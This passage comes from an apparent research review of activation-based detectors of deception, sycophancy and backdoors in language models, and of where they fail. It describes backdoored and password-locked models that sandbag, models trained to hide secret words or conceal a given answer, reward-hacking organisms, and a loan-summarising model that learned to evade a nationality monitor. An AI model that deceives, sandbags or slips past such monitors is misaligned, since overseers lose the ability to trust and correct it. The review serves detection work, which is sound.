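Later tests give little reason to expect the same success elsewhere. When von Klinski and colleagues used the "helpful AI" direction to detect false statements by their invented characters, it scored 0.549, and 0.325 when both answers followed the same prompt. This shows that the direction does not detect dishonesty in general, though it doesn't contradict the original result because they were not testing backdoors.

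Liars' Bench includes models that answer reading questions falsely when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain family. Al Zami and colleagues tested these models with a direction meant to show whether a model knows an answer. They built it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. They also ran the backdoored model's transcripts through the original model, which has no backdoor. If the original's activations also separate the transcripts, the text alone is enough to tell them apart. In every test, either the original's activations did separate them or the direction did no better on the backdoored model than random directions could.

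The wrong answer a backdoor triggers might not be a lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model could learn to give a wrong answer after a certain phrase as a reflex, without representing it as wrong. If so, proxy tasks for lying have little in common with the backdoor, and if a reader trained on them failed to detect it, that would not be evidence of how well the reader detects lies.

The lie proxies have a more promising use before the trigger is known. An auditor could ask the model whether it has a backdoor and test whether its denial is a lie, but this requires the model to know the answer. Cooney and colleagues questioned three password-locked models, which performed well only when given a password. Asked simply whether they were password locked, two of the three said yes, but so did a model without a lock. When the question mentioned evaluations and sandbagging, all three locked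 models said no. If these models don't know about their own locks, their denials aren't lies, and a lie detector would have little to detect.

Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many different model organisms. The builder would need to test such a detector on backdoors planted by a different method to see whether it had learned more than the traces of one training method.

### One broad reader or several matched ones

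Natarajan and colleagues argue for matching each reader to a kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on instructed lies, mostly for Gemma 2 9B, while varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Collecting facts about more subjects is therefore unlikely to help much, but replacing "be deceptive" with a more specific instruction could.

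They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Choice of instructions | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen from the test results | 0.797 |

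The single best pair gained 0.032, and the matched pairs gained 0.108. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on a dataset of lies told under pressure, using instructions about lying under pressure. Reversing the sign of the standard probe would have given 0.626, so much of this gain comes from correcting the probe's direction. In one case, a spokesperson for Boeing gave a truthful but damaging answer. The standard probe flagged it as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie, while a probe trained on outright lies classified it correctly.

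The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best probes, and the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. To check how much noise affected the ranking, they split each dataset, picked the best probe on one half and ranked the probes again on the other. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Most of the ranking is therefore probably real, but a builder still needs target labels to find it.

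Someone without labels would have to choose a probe by the name of the deception it was trained to detect. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data for 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16, compared with about 3 expected by chance, so the name is a useful guide but far from a reliable one. Some kinds with different names may also differ little in the activations, because probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies gave very similar scores.

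Matching the instructions also closed only about a third of the gap to probes trained on each dataset's own examples, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The benefit may not hold for other models. Cooney and colleagues tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data on 31 models, and the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

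The evidence that one reader can detect many kinds of lie comes from training on several kinds together. Ying and colleagues' combined probe worked on every dataset, including sycophancy, but it had been trained on examples from each, so the result doesn't show whether it would detect a new kind. They recommend training on the most diverse data possible and warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

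Al Zami and colleagues ran the fairer test, training the probe on every dataset except the one used to test it. Its average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset. Excluding the denials of knowledge, the average was 0.915. If the training was otherwise the same, these averages imply a score of only about 0.53 on the denials. Training on more datasets helped with lies that resembled something in the mixture, but not with the kind in which the wording misleads. More variety within one kind of proxy did not always help either. The researchers' character-based direction scored 0.881 when built from 150 role-play questions of ten types, and 0.911 when built from the best single type.

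A builder could also run many matched probes at once, since each takes almost no compute, but every added probe can raise more false alarms. If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of honest answers, together they flag $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, and the probes would then miss many lies. Probes with similar scores would raise fewer separate alarms, but they would also add less coverage.

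Given the leave-one-out result, a broad mixture of proxy tasks is the better starting point for a builder without target labels, provided it includes examples that separate dishonesty from obedience and from wording. Matched readers make more sense when the threat is known and there are enough labelled cases to check the match. On this evidence, sycophancy about facts, sycophancy about opinions and active backdoors should each have their own test set, even if they share a reader.

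One compromise is to name the property at the time of reading. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o a question about a passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activations that followed the question. These probes outperformed probes trained without the question, particularly when labels were scarce or the test data differed from the training data. The tasks were moderation, factual errors and sentiment, so the result may not extend to deception.

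The "did you lie?" probe applies the same idea to lying. On Gemma 4 31B, it passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading features almost perfectly. But when true and false answers both followed a character's prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. A flat-earth character who says that the Earth is round is lying by their own beliefs, and the probe may have picked up what the model would count as a lie instead of what the probe's builder would. An activation oracle could misread "deception" in the same way.

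## Passing a training task without reading the model's state

An activation reader can do well on its auxiliary tasks and still learn nothing that helps it detect deception. It may reconstruct the text that the subject model was processing and answer from that, which is called text inversion, or it may answer from its own world knowledge. Either shortcut can lower the loss on many of the usual training tasks, so a low loss is weak evidence that the reader has learned anything else. The first public oracles did poorly on most of the tests that researchers built to make these shortcuts fail. Newer training objectives reward the shortcuts less, but none has removed the problem.

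### Text inversion and prior knowledge

Text inversion can look like real detection. Suppose a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's B" and the assistant answers B. An oracle that recovers the user's sentence can guess that the assistant is being sycophantic. Anyone with the transcript could make the same guess, and the guess would be wrong if the assistant would have chosen B anyway.

Let $x$ be the text and $f$ the subject model's computation up to the chosen layer, so that the activations are $h = f(x)$. In most auxiliary tasks the label depends only on the text, $y = g(x)$. For example, a film review is positive whichever model processes it. A reader can therefore get a perfect score by recovering $x$ from $h$ and computing $g(x)$, even if it has learned little about $f$. But whether an answer is sycophantic also depends on $f$. An oracle starts as a copy of the subject model, so in principle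 it could recover the text and repeat the subject model's computation. That would fail if fine-tuning changed the subject model after the copy was made, or if the oracle recovered only part of the text.

The other shortcut is possible because an oracle is a language model with its own knowledge. If the subject model's activations come from a sentence about the United States and the question asks for the country's currency, the oracle can identify the country from the activations and fill in "the dollar" on its own, even if the activations don't represent the dollar.

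*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested readers on questions of this kind, which earlier work had used as a benchmark. Readers trained on Pan and colleagues' system-prompt questions averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B and 61% with Ministral 8B. The same two models averaged 64% and 68% when given the text without activations.

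The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct text from activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions using the reconstructions. This method got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the activation reader. On questions about athletes' sports, it got 76%, compared with the reader's 84%. Reconstructing the text is therefore enough to explain most of the reader's score, although this doesn't prove that the reader works that way.

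### Why neighbouring text rewards text inversion

In most of the examples in Karvonen and colleagues' training mixture, the oracle has to produce neighbouring text. Producing the previous tokens is text inversion. To produce the next tokens, the oracle can recover the recent text and continue it, as any language model would. Bauer and colleagues object that on web text this takes little knowledge of what the subject model is computing. The loss on this task falls very predictably with more training, but they warn that the oracle may only be fitting surface statistics.

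Too much of this training can stop a model from answering the question it is given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce up to 50 tokens of preceding text, using between 16,000 and 3 million examples, and then fine-tuned each copy on the system-prompt questions. In a test about hints, the copies trained on 2 and 3 million examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering.

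With less of it, the same training often worked about as well as a much more resource-intensive method. Karvonen and colleagues also found that training on neighbouring text improved an oracle when the total number of examples stayed fixed. The oracle seems to learn something useful about activations from the task along with the shortcut, so a builder needs a test that separates the two.

### PersonaQA as a control

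Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA for this purpose. Fine-tuning taught the subject model six attributes of each invented person, such as a favourite food. The reader had not trained on these people's biographies, and it received activations from text that did not mention the attribute, so it could not get the answer by recovering the text.

A name can still be a clue to an attribute, since someone called Maria Silva is more likely to come from Brazil than from Japan. The researchers therefore made a second version that shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third that used fantasy words for both names and attributes. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama.

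| Version of PersonaQA | Model given only the text | Trained activation reader |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

Shuffling the attributes eliminated nearly all of the reader's success. When given activations from the subject model that had learned the shuffled attributes, the reader was better at identifying the original attributes, which it could guess from the names, than the shuffled ones.

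In another experiment, the researchers taught the reader the fantasy biographies and gave it activations from a subject model that had never seen them. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report. This one averaged 27%, compared with 24% when the subject model did know the biographies. (There were at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so guessing would have got 10% or more.)

Karvonen and colleagues used their own shuffled version and got the better results reported earlier, with about 14% accuracy even for the open-weight models. Neither shortcut easily explains this, because the text contains only a name and the names don't predict the attributes. It is unclear how accurate a reader could be on this test. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts, so the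 activations may not represent the facts very reliably.

It is also unclear how much of the 14% is lucky guessing. An oracle that has learned to name one common food will be right more often than an untrained model that produces rambling text. Giving the oracle activations from the wrong person would measure this, since any answers that were still correct would be guesses.

### Tests on safety-relevant tasks

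In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the public Qwen3 oracles on tasks where text inversion should not help. In the arithmetic test, they gave the subject model a problem, saved its activations before it produced any part of the answer, and had the oracle predict the answer from them. The oracle gave the same few numbers for every problem, always including 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was −8,369. The researchers did not check whether the oracle ranked the correct answer high among its alternatives.

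The missing-information test used 25 pairs of problems. One version in each pair was complete, and the other left out information needed to solve it, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers picked 54 short phrases from the subject model's reasoning that fit either version. For each phrase, the oracle received activations from the same words following the complete problem and following the incomplete one.

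The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems, so its rate for the incomplete ones must have been about the same, and it never identified the missing fact. This rules out the oracle having read anything deeper in these cases, but it doesn't show that there was anything to find. A short neutral phrase may carry little information about a gap that the subject model had not detected.

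The sycophancy test used moral dilemmas on which the subject model reliably changed its verdict when the user expressed a preference. Its written reasoning then defended the new verdict without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish these replies from those given when the user stated no preference, and it reached an AUROC of 0.60 with activations from the whole reply. A probe scored 0.77, but on its own training data. All the sycophantic replies gave one verdict and all the others gave the opposite one, so the probe may have detected the verdict rather than sycophancy.

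With only ten prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the result is compatible with a detector that performs at chance and, barely, with one that is quite good.

The oracle did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers removed the answers that a language model could give from the preceding text, only about 5% of its answers were both correct and specific. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model abandoned it for a different reason. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, it was repeating a keyword from just before the activations it had received.

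Jakkli and colleagues used an oracle to find out what Qwen was concealing about topics censored in China. Because the oracle had started as a copy of Qwen, it could answer from facts it had already learned instead of from the activations. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, which suggests that oracle training had weakened the censorship. Jakkli and colleagues recommend running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

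### The bias towards "No"

Bauer and colleagues reply that the poor result on sycophancy comes largely from how answers were scored. They point out that on their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an AUROC of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 0.50, because it was biased towards answering "No".

This explanation fits accuracy better than the earlier result, which was already an AUROC. If Jakkli and colleagues calculated the AUROC from graded scores, a constant preference for "No" could not have lowered it. If they used plain yes/no answers, the AUROC would equal the average of the accuracies on sycophantic and other cases, and an oracle that always answers "No" would get 0.5.

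Jakkli and colleagues also used a larger model for this test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, while Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version. Both drew on the same collection of dilemmas, but Jakkli and colleagues selected cases in which the reasoning never mentions the user's preference. If some of the reasoning in Bauer and colleagues' task reveals the preference, text inversion could account for part of the 0.83. The rescoring shows that the oracle's answers contain a useful signal, but not that the signal comes from anything beyond the text.

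*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on finding a secret word. For all four, scoring every candidate word was more accurate than letting the oracle write its answer freely. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. Scoring requires a list of possible answers, which is easy to write for "Is this sycophantic?" but impossible for an unknown hidden goal.

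For open-ended questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling ten answers and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. On a secret-word task, this filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept only 19.4% of the cases and discarded about three fifths of the correct answers.

They also found that oracles need more activations than some tests provide. When asked to explain why the model changes its line of reasoning, their oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed more than about 20 to outscore an ordinary Qwen3-8B that was given the full text. Jakkli and colleagues supplied only a few activations in their version of this task, which probably made the oracle look worse than it was.

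### Oracles that learned to ignore a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, describes a case where training an oracle on activations from the model it would audit made the oracle much worse. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained one oracle on each copy's activations and a base oracle on the original model's. All the oracles had the same training tasks, taken from Karvonen and colleagues.

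| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on any of the fine-tuned copies lowered its score by 23 points, and training it on a copy with the same secret word lowered the score by another 36. These figures are for copies that gave helpful hints and whose fine-tuning data was all about the secret word. On copies trained to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

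The information was still inside the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations near its output identified the hidden word far more often than chance. The probe may partly have detected the fine-tuned copy instead of the word, but a further experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers switched off the oracle's adapter only in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word went back up. The oracle had apparently learned not to pass the word on to its output.

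The loss of ability was also specific to the word, not the model. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, an oracle trained on the leaf copy gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on the moon copy did the opposite.

A likely explanation starts from what stays the same during training. Write each activation from the leaf copy as

$$h = h_{\text{text}} + c$$

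where $c$ is a trace of "leaf" that fine-tuning leaves behind in nearly every activation. The training questions are about film reviews, system prompts and neighbouring text, so "leaf" is hardly ever the right answer. Whenever $c$ makes the oracle more likely to say "leaf", the loss rises, and training weakens the connection. The base oracle never meets $c$ in training and has no reason to ignore it.

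The study doesn't test this account directly. The account depends on the trace being present in ordinary text, and the evidence for that is mixed. On unrelated prompts, a probe could tell the copies apart almost perfectly, but another method sometimes ranked the secret word no higher than chance would. The experiments also cover only one base model and five words.

If the account is right, activations from the target model help only when the training questions depend on what is unusual about that model. An oracle trained on a sycophantic assistant's activations, but asked only about sentiment and grammar, could learn to ignore whatever sycophancy adds to every activation. This would be negative transfer caused by changing the inputs rather than adding a task, so a score that compares tasks by name would miss it. Bauer and colleagues consider training on fine-tuned models' activations a promising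 direction. Such training should include some questions whose answers depend on the fine-tuning.

### Questions about text not yet written

Bauer and colleagues tried to make text inversion less useful with new training questions about reasoning that comes after the activations. They instructed the language model that writes the questions to choose something that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but that the activations could plausibly reveal.

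With all the changes to the recipe combined, a score for avoiding false statements rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and answers became more specific. The oracle also improved on a test that gives it the same words from different contexts and checks whether its answer changes. This test is similar to the one with missing information.

The remaining weakness is that later text is often predictable from earlier text. A question-writer can misjudge how much the earlier text reveals, and the oracle then gets credit for an ordinary guess. In one early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a comparison model that received the whole preceding text and no activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, and they point out that the comparison model is a copy of the subject model and can compute the same activations itself. Even so, if the result held up, a builder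 who has the transcript would have little reason to prefer the oracle.

They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the oracle for changing its answer when the activations came from a different context. Some test scores rose and others fell, and the language model judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad.

### A bottleneck of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, the reader has two parts. An encoder turns each activation $a$ into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, answers questions from that list:

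$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector for the decoder. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it cannot select only the information relevant to one question. The decoder receives this vector instead of the original activation, so a person can trace its answer to concepts with readable descriptions.

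The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The encoder received Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 16 tokens, and the decoder learned to predict the next 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its user. They based the labels on whether Llama's replies consistently reflected the assumption.

The best evidence against text inversion comes from a test with injected concepts. The subject model received only the message "Hi." while the researchers added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to its activations. The message contained no clue to the concept, but the decoder named it much more often than a reader that was trained on the same data and had no bottleneck.

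In another test, the user asked for a very large prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the subject model tended to invent a clever trick and hide that it had been given the answer, while the decoder often reported the real shortcut. This result is less convincing because the activations came from the user's message, so the decoder could have recovered those words, and some of its answers repeat the phrase "top-secret shortcut".

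The bottleneck is too wide to prevent this. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits per token, while identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary takes only 17. The initial training also rewards predicting neighbouring web text, as the older oracles' training did.

The bottleneck can also discard useful information. For one way of disguising harmful requests, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder recognised them, even though the decoder had trained only with it. More training data generally improved results, but measures of how readable the concepts were began to level off at around 100 million tokens.

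Tracing an answer to its concepts also requires care. The decoder attributed about half of the subject model's refusals to worry about legal liability. A concept whose description mentions legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. This doesn't confirm the attribution, because the description also mentions full stops and the concept might have been responding to punctuation.

### Reconstructing the activation

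A natural language autoencoder has no question to answer. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, must recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the description of $h$ and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. They first fine-tune both models on text summaries written by Claude, since the verbalizer otherwise produces nonsense. After this step, the reconstruction accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raises that to between 60% and 80%.

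The verbalizer's prompt is always the same, so it can guess less from the wording of a question. In one trial, AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it. Agents with an autoencoder found the cause of its behavior without access to its training data, which agents could not do reliably with earlier tools. An autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't reveal the cause.

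Quoting the text is still a good way to earn the reward. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) supplied one version of the autoencoder with activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, and no description, accounted for 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the autoencoder itself, so most of the autoencoder's score was available from nearby text.

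They also found that reconstruction could keep improving while the descriptions became less useful to an auditor. Descriptions of how Qwen3-8B had solved a mathematics problem got better early in training and then worse, as did clues to when a book was written. Details that helped more with reconstructing the activation may have replaced the solution method in the descriptions.

One of their results is hard to explain by text inversion alone. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the essay itself, under almost every wording of the question. The descriptions apparently contained information that Qwen had computed but could not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did even better from the essay, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the activations.

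A description can be false even if it allows a good reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, just as "the man drinking champagne" can direct you to the right guest even if his glass contains water. If a description reads "the model suspects a test", the activation might represent only that the prompt is oddly worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had shown that such descriptions became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic, but this would happen whether the activation represented suspicion or odd wording.

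There is some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether the description is true. Removing true claims about the text from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the effect was too noisy to check single claims. Translating descriptions into French barely hurt reconstruction, which makes a hidden code unlikely. But the truth checks covered only claims about the text, which anyone can verify, not claims about what the model believes.

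Attempts to reduce false claims have had some success. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Rewarding accuracy only in a short final phase improved it with little loss elsewhere. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the objective so that a description has to distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations. For example, suppose that under one distribution an entry of the activation is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and under another it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary reconstruction gives no credit for telling the two apart. The new objective kept the gains in usefulness on three families of models while limiting the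 growth of unsupported details.

For sycophancy, a reader needs to reveal whether the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind. Each claim in the test predicts that an edit to a prompt will change how often a behaviour occurs. The researchers ran the edits and counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less. Bazzani and Mossing report that several methods that use activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the outcomes no better than a method that used only the transcript.

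Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result on their own test of whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the autoencoder helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. If so, better auxiliary tasks cannot supply that information, and rerunning the subject model without the user's opinion would be a more direct way to get it.

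## Whether an affinity score can choose tasks for a property without labels

Almost every affinity score needs labelled examples of the target. Without them, a builder could measure affinity on a *stand-in*, a labelled property that resembles the target, and keep the auxiliary tasks that help most with it. For example, the stand-in for deception might be concealment in a model trained to hide a secret word.

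As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used an affinity estimator to choose an activation reader's training mixture. The case for trying it rests on evidence from other kinds of model and on five premises:

1. A labelled stand-in for the target exists.
2. Tasks that help with the stand-in also help with the real property.
3. A lower loss means a better reader.
4. Scores from short training runs still hold at the end of a full run.
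5. Scores for pairs of tasks predict how whole mixtures perform.

The plan does not need the premise about loss if the builder trains real readers and measures their AUROC. It also does not need the premise about pairs if the builder tests whole mixtures.

### Finding a labelled stand-in

Model organisms are the best reason to think that labelled stand-ins exist for properties without labels. Researchers who train a model to hide the word "leaf" know what it is hiding, so they can produce as many labelled transcripts as they like. Sycophancy may not need a stand-in, because researchers can run the model with and without the user's opinion and see whether its answer changes.

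Deception is harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label a case this way, researchers have to know the model's beliefs and goals.

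Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not aim to mislead her. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of wording. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

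Role-play causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but also described its character's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The answer counts as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

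A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Fine-tuning a belief into the model doesn't avoid this problem, because researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief. If they also train it to lie about the belief, they can no longer check by asking it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender that the model acts on but does not reveal.

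A defender of stand-ins can reply that ranking tasks requires less accurate labels than certifying a detector. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of deceptive and honest cases, and a random fraction $e$ of each has the wrong label. A reader whose true AUROC is $A$ will then score, on average,

$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A-0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a reader with a true score of 0.85 would score 0.78 and one with a true score of 0.80 would score 0.74, so the better reader still ranks first. But the errors that Smith and colleagues describe are not random. If most of the cases labelled "deceptive" are role-play, the top-ranked task may be the one that best teaches a reader to recognise fiction. The premise is therefore reasonable for sycophancy and planted secrets, but doubtful for strategic deception.

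### From the stand-in to the real property

Even with perfect labels, a stand-in is useful only if it ranks the tasks in roughly the same order as the real property would. Some evidence suggests that it could, since many kinds of lie seem to share a direction in activation space. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple deception works on strategic deception, though they don't rule out that such detectors will.

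Stand-ins made by fine-tuning have a more specific weakness, which is that the fine-tuning can leave readable traces in their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models. Some were trained on false facts about subjects such as baking, some on bad advice, and some to hide a word. One had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations across passages at each of the first five tokens.

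These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant, depending on the kind of organism and the model. An AI agent given the differences and five prompts to the models identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 prompts but not the differences.

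The traces look like a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example shares a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. Replacing this part of the activations with the original model's made three small models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

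A task could therefore score well on a model organism because it teaches the reader to spot a constant theme. A model that had learned to deceive during broad training might have no such theme. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data reduces the problem. In tests with false facts, one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, the models sometimes learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so anyone who adds unrelated text has to check that the organism still has the intended property.

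Most stand-ins also have a clean original model to train the oracle on, but a model that is already deceptive when the builder gets it may have no clean version. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* that an oracle trained on a model with an unwanted behaviour became unreliable at detecting that behaviour. They used models fixated on Italian food or on military submarines. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was trained on but detected the other one, and the same pattern appeared in 20 models with secret words.

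A task that helps when the oracle trains on a clean original might thus be useless without one. The builder can test for this by training some of the candidate readers on the organism's own activations. It also helps to use stand-ins made in different ways, because a task that helps on all of them is less likely to depend on one method's side effects. Stand-ins can disagree, though. The change to the oracle mixture that raised AUROC on reward hacking by 0.142 lowered it on WeirdChat by 0.144, so either evaluation would have been a bad stand-in for the other.

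### Loss and the ability to read activations

Gradient-based scores estimate how a task changes the loss on the stand-in. One reason to use loss is that a reader that assigns higher probabilities to correct answers has usually learned something. Another is that more training tends to improve detection. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the observer's mean AUROC on five evaluations at first rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples.

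Bauer and colleagues warn that a falling loss does not always improve evaluation results, and give the neighbouring-text task as their main example. Judging a task by its own training loss can therefore mislead a builder.

The loss on the stand-in can also be misleading. Let $s$ be the log-odds that an oracle gives to "Yes" when asked whether a reply is deceptive, and suppose that a bias towards "No" gives $s=-2$ for a deceptive reply and $s=-4$ for an honest one. The average loss is 1.07. A new auxiliary task removes the bias and raises both values by 3, to 1 and −1. The average loss drops to 0.31, so a score based on loss would rate this task very highly. But the AUROC is unchanged, because the oracle already ranked the two replies correctly.

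The builder can avoid this by measuring the loss on pairs. If $s^+$ is the log-odds for a deceptive reply and $s^-$ for an honest one, the loss

$$\ell = \log\big(1+e^{-(s^+-s^-)}\big)$$

depends only on the difference between them. In the example it is 0.13 both before and after. It has a gradient, so methods such as TAG could use it in place of the ordinary loss. It would still reward a reader for text inversion, which calls for a separate control.

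### Whether short runs are long enough

Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their evaluations in the first 10% of oracle training. This is the best evidence for short runs because it comes from oracles and from evaluation scores instead of losses. How short a run can be is less clear, because they equate 10% with about 200,000 tokens, but a tenth of the 50 million tokens in their main comparisons would be 5 million.

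The early ranking of tasks can also differ from the final one, even when readers make most of their progress early. Suppose two readers start at an AUROC of 0.50. After a tenth of training, the reader with task A is at 0.80 and the reader with task B is at 0.78, but they finish at 0.82 and 0.84. Both made more than four fifths of their progress in the first tenth, but a builder who stopped there would have chosen the wrong task. In Standley and colleagues' visual networks, losses after a fifth of the data had a correlation of only 0.49 with final losses.

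Short runs are safer for rejecting bad tasks than for choosing between good ones. A builder could train ten readers for an hour each, continue the best five to three hours, and continue the best two to the full ten hours. This takes $10 + 5 \times 2 + 2 \times 7 = 34$ hours, compared with 100 for training all ten fully. The readers need the same learning-rate schedule throughout, since a rate that falls to zero after one hour would stop them from learning.

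Dataset size can also distort the comparison. A tenth of the usual million examples is 100,000, but each classification dataset in Karvonen and colleagues' mixture has only 48,000. A reader trained on one of these alone would go through each example about twice, while a reader trained on neighbouring text would not repeat any.

### From pairs to whole mixtures

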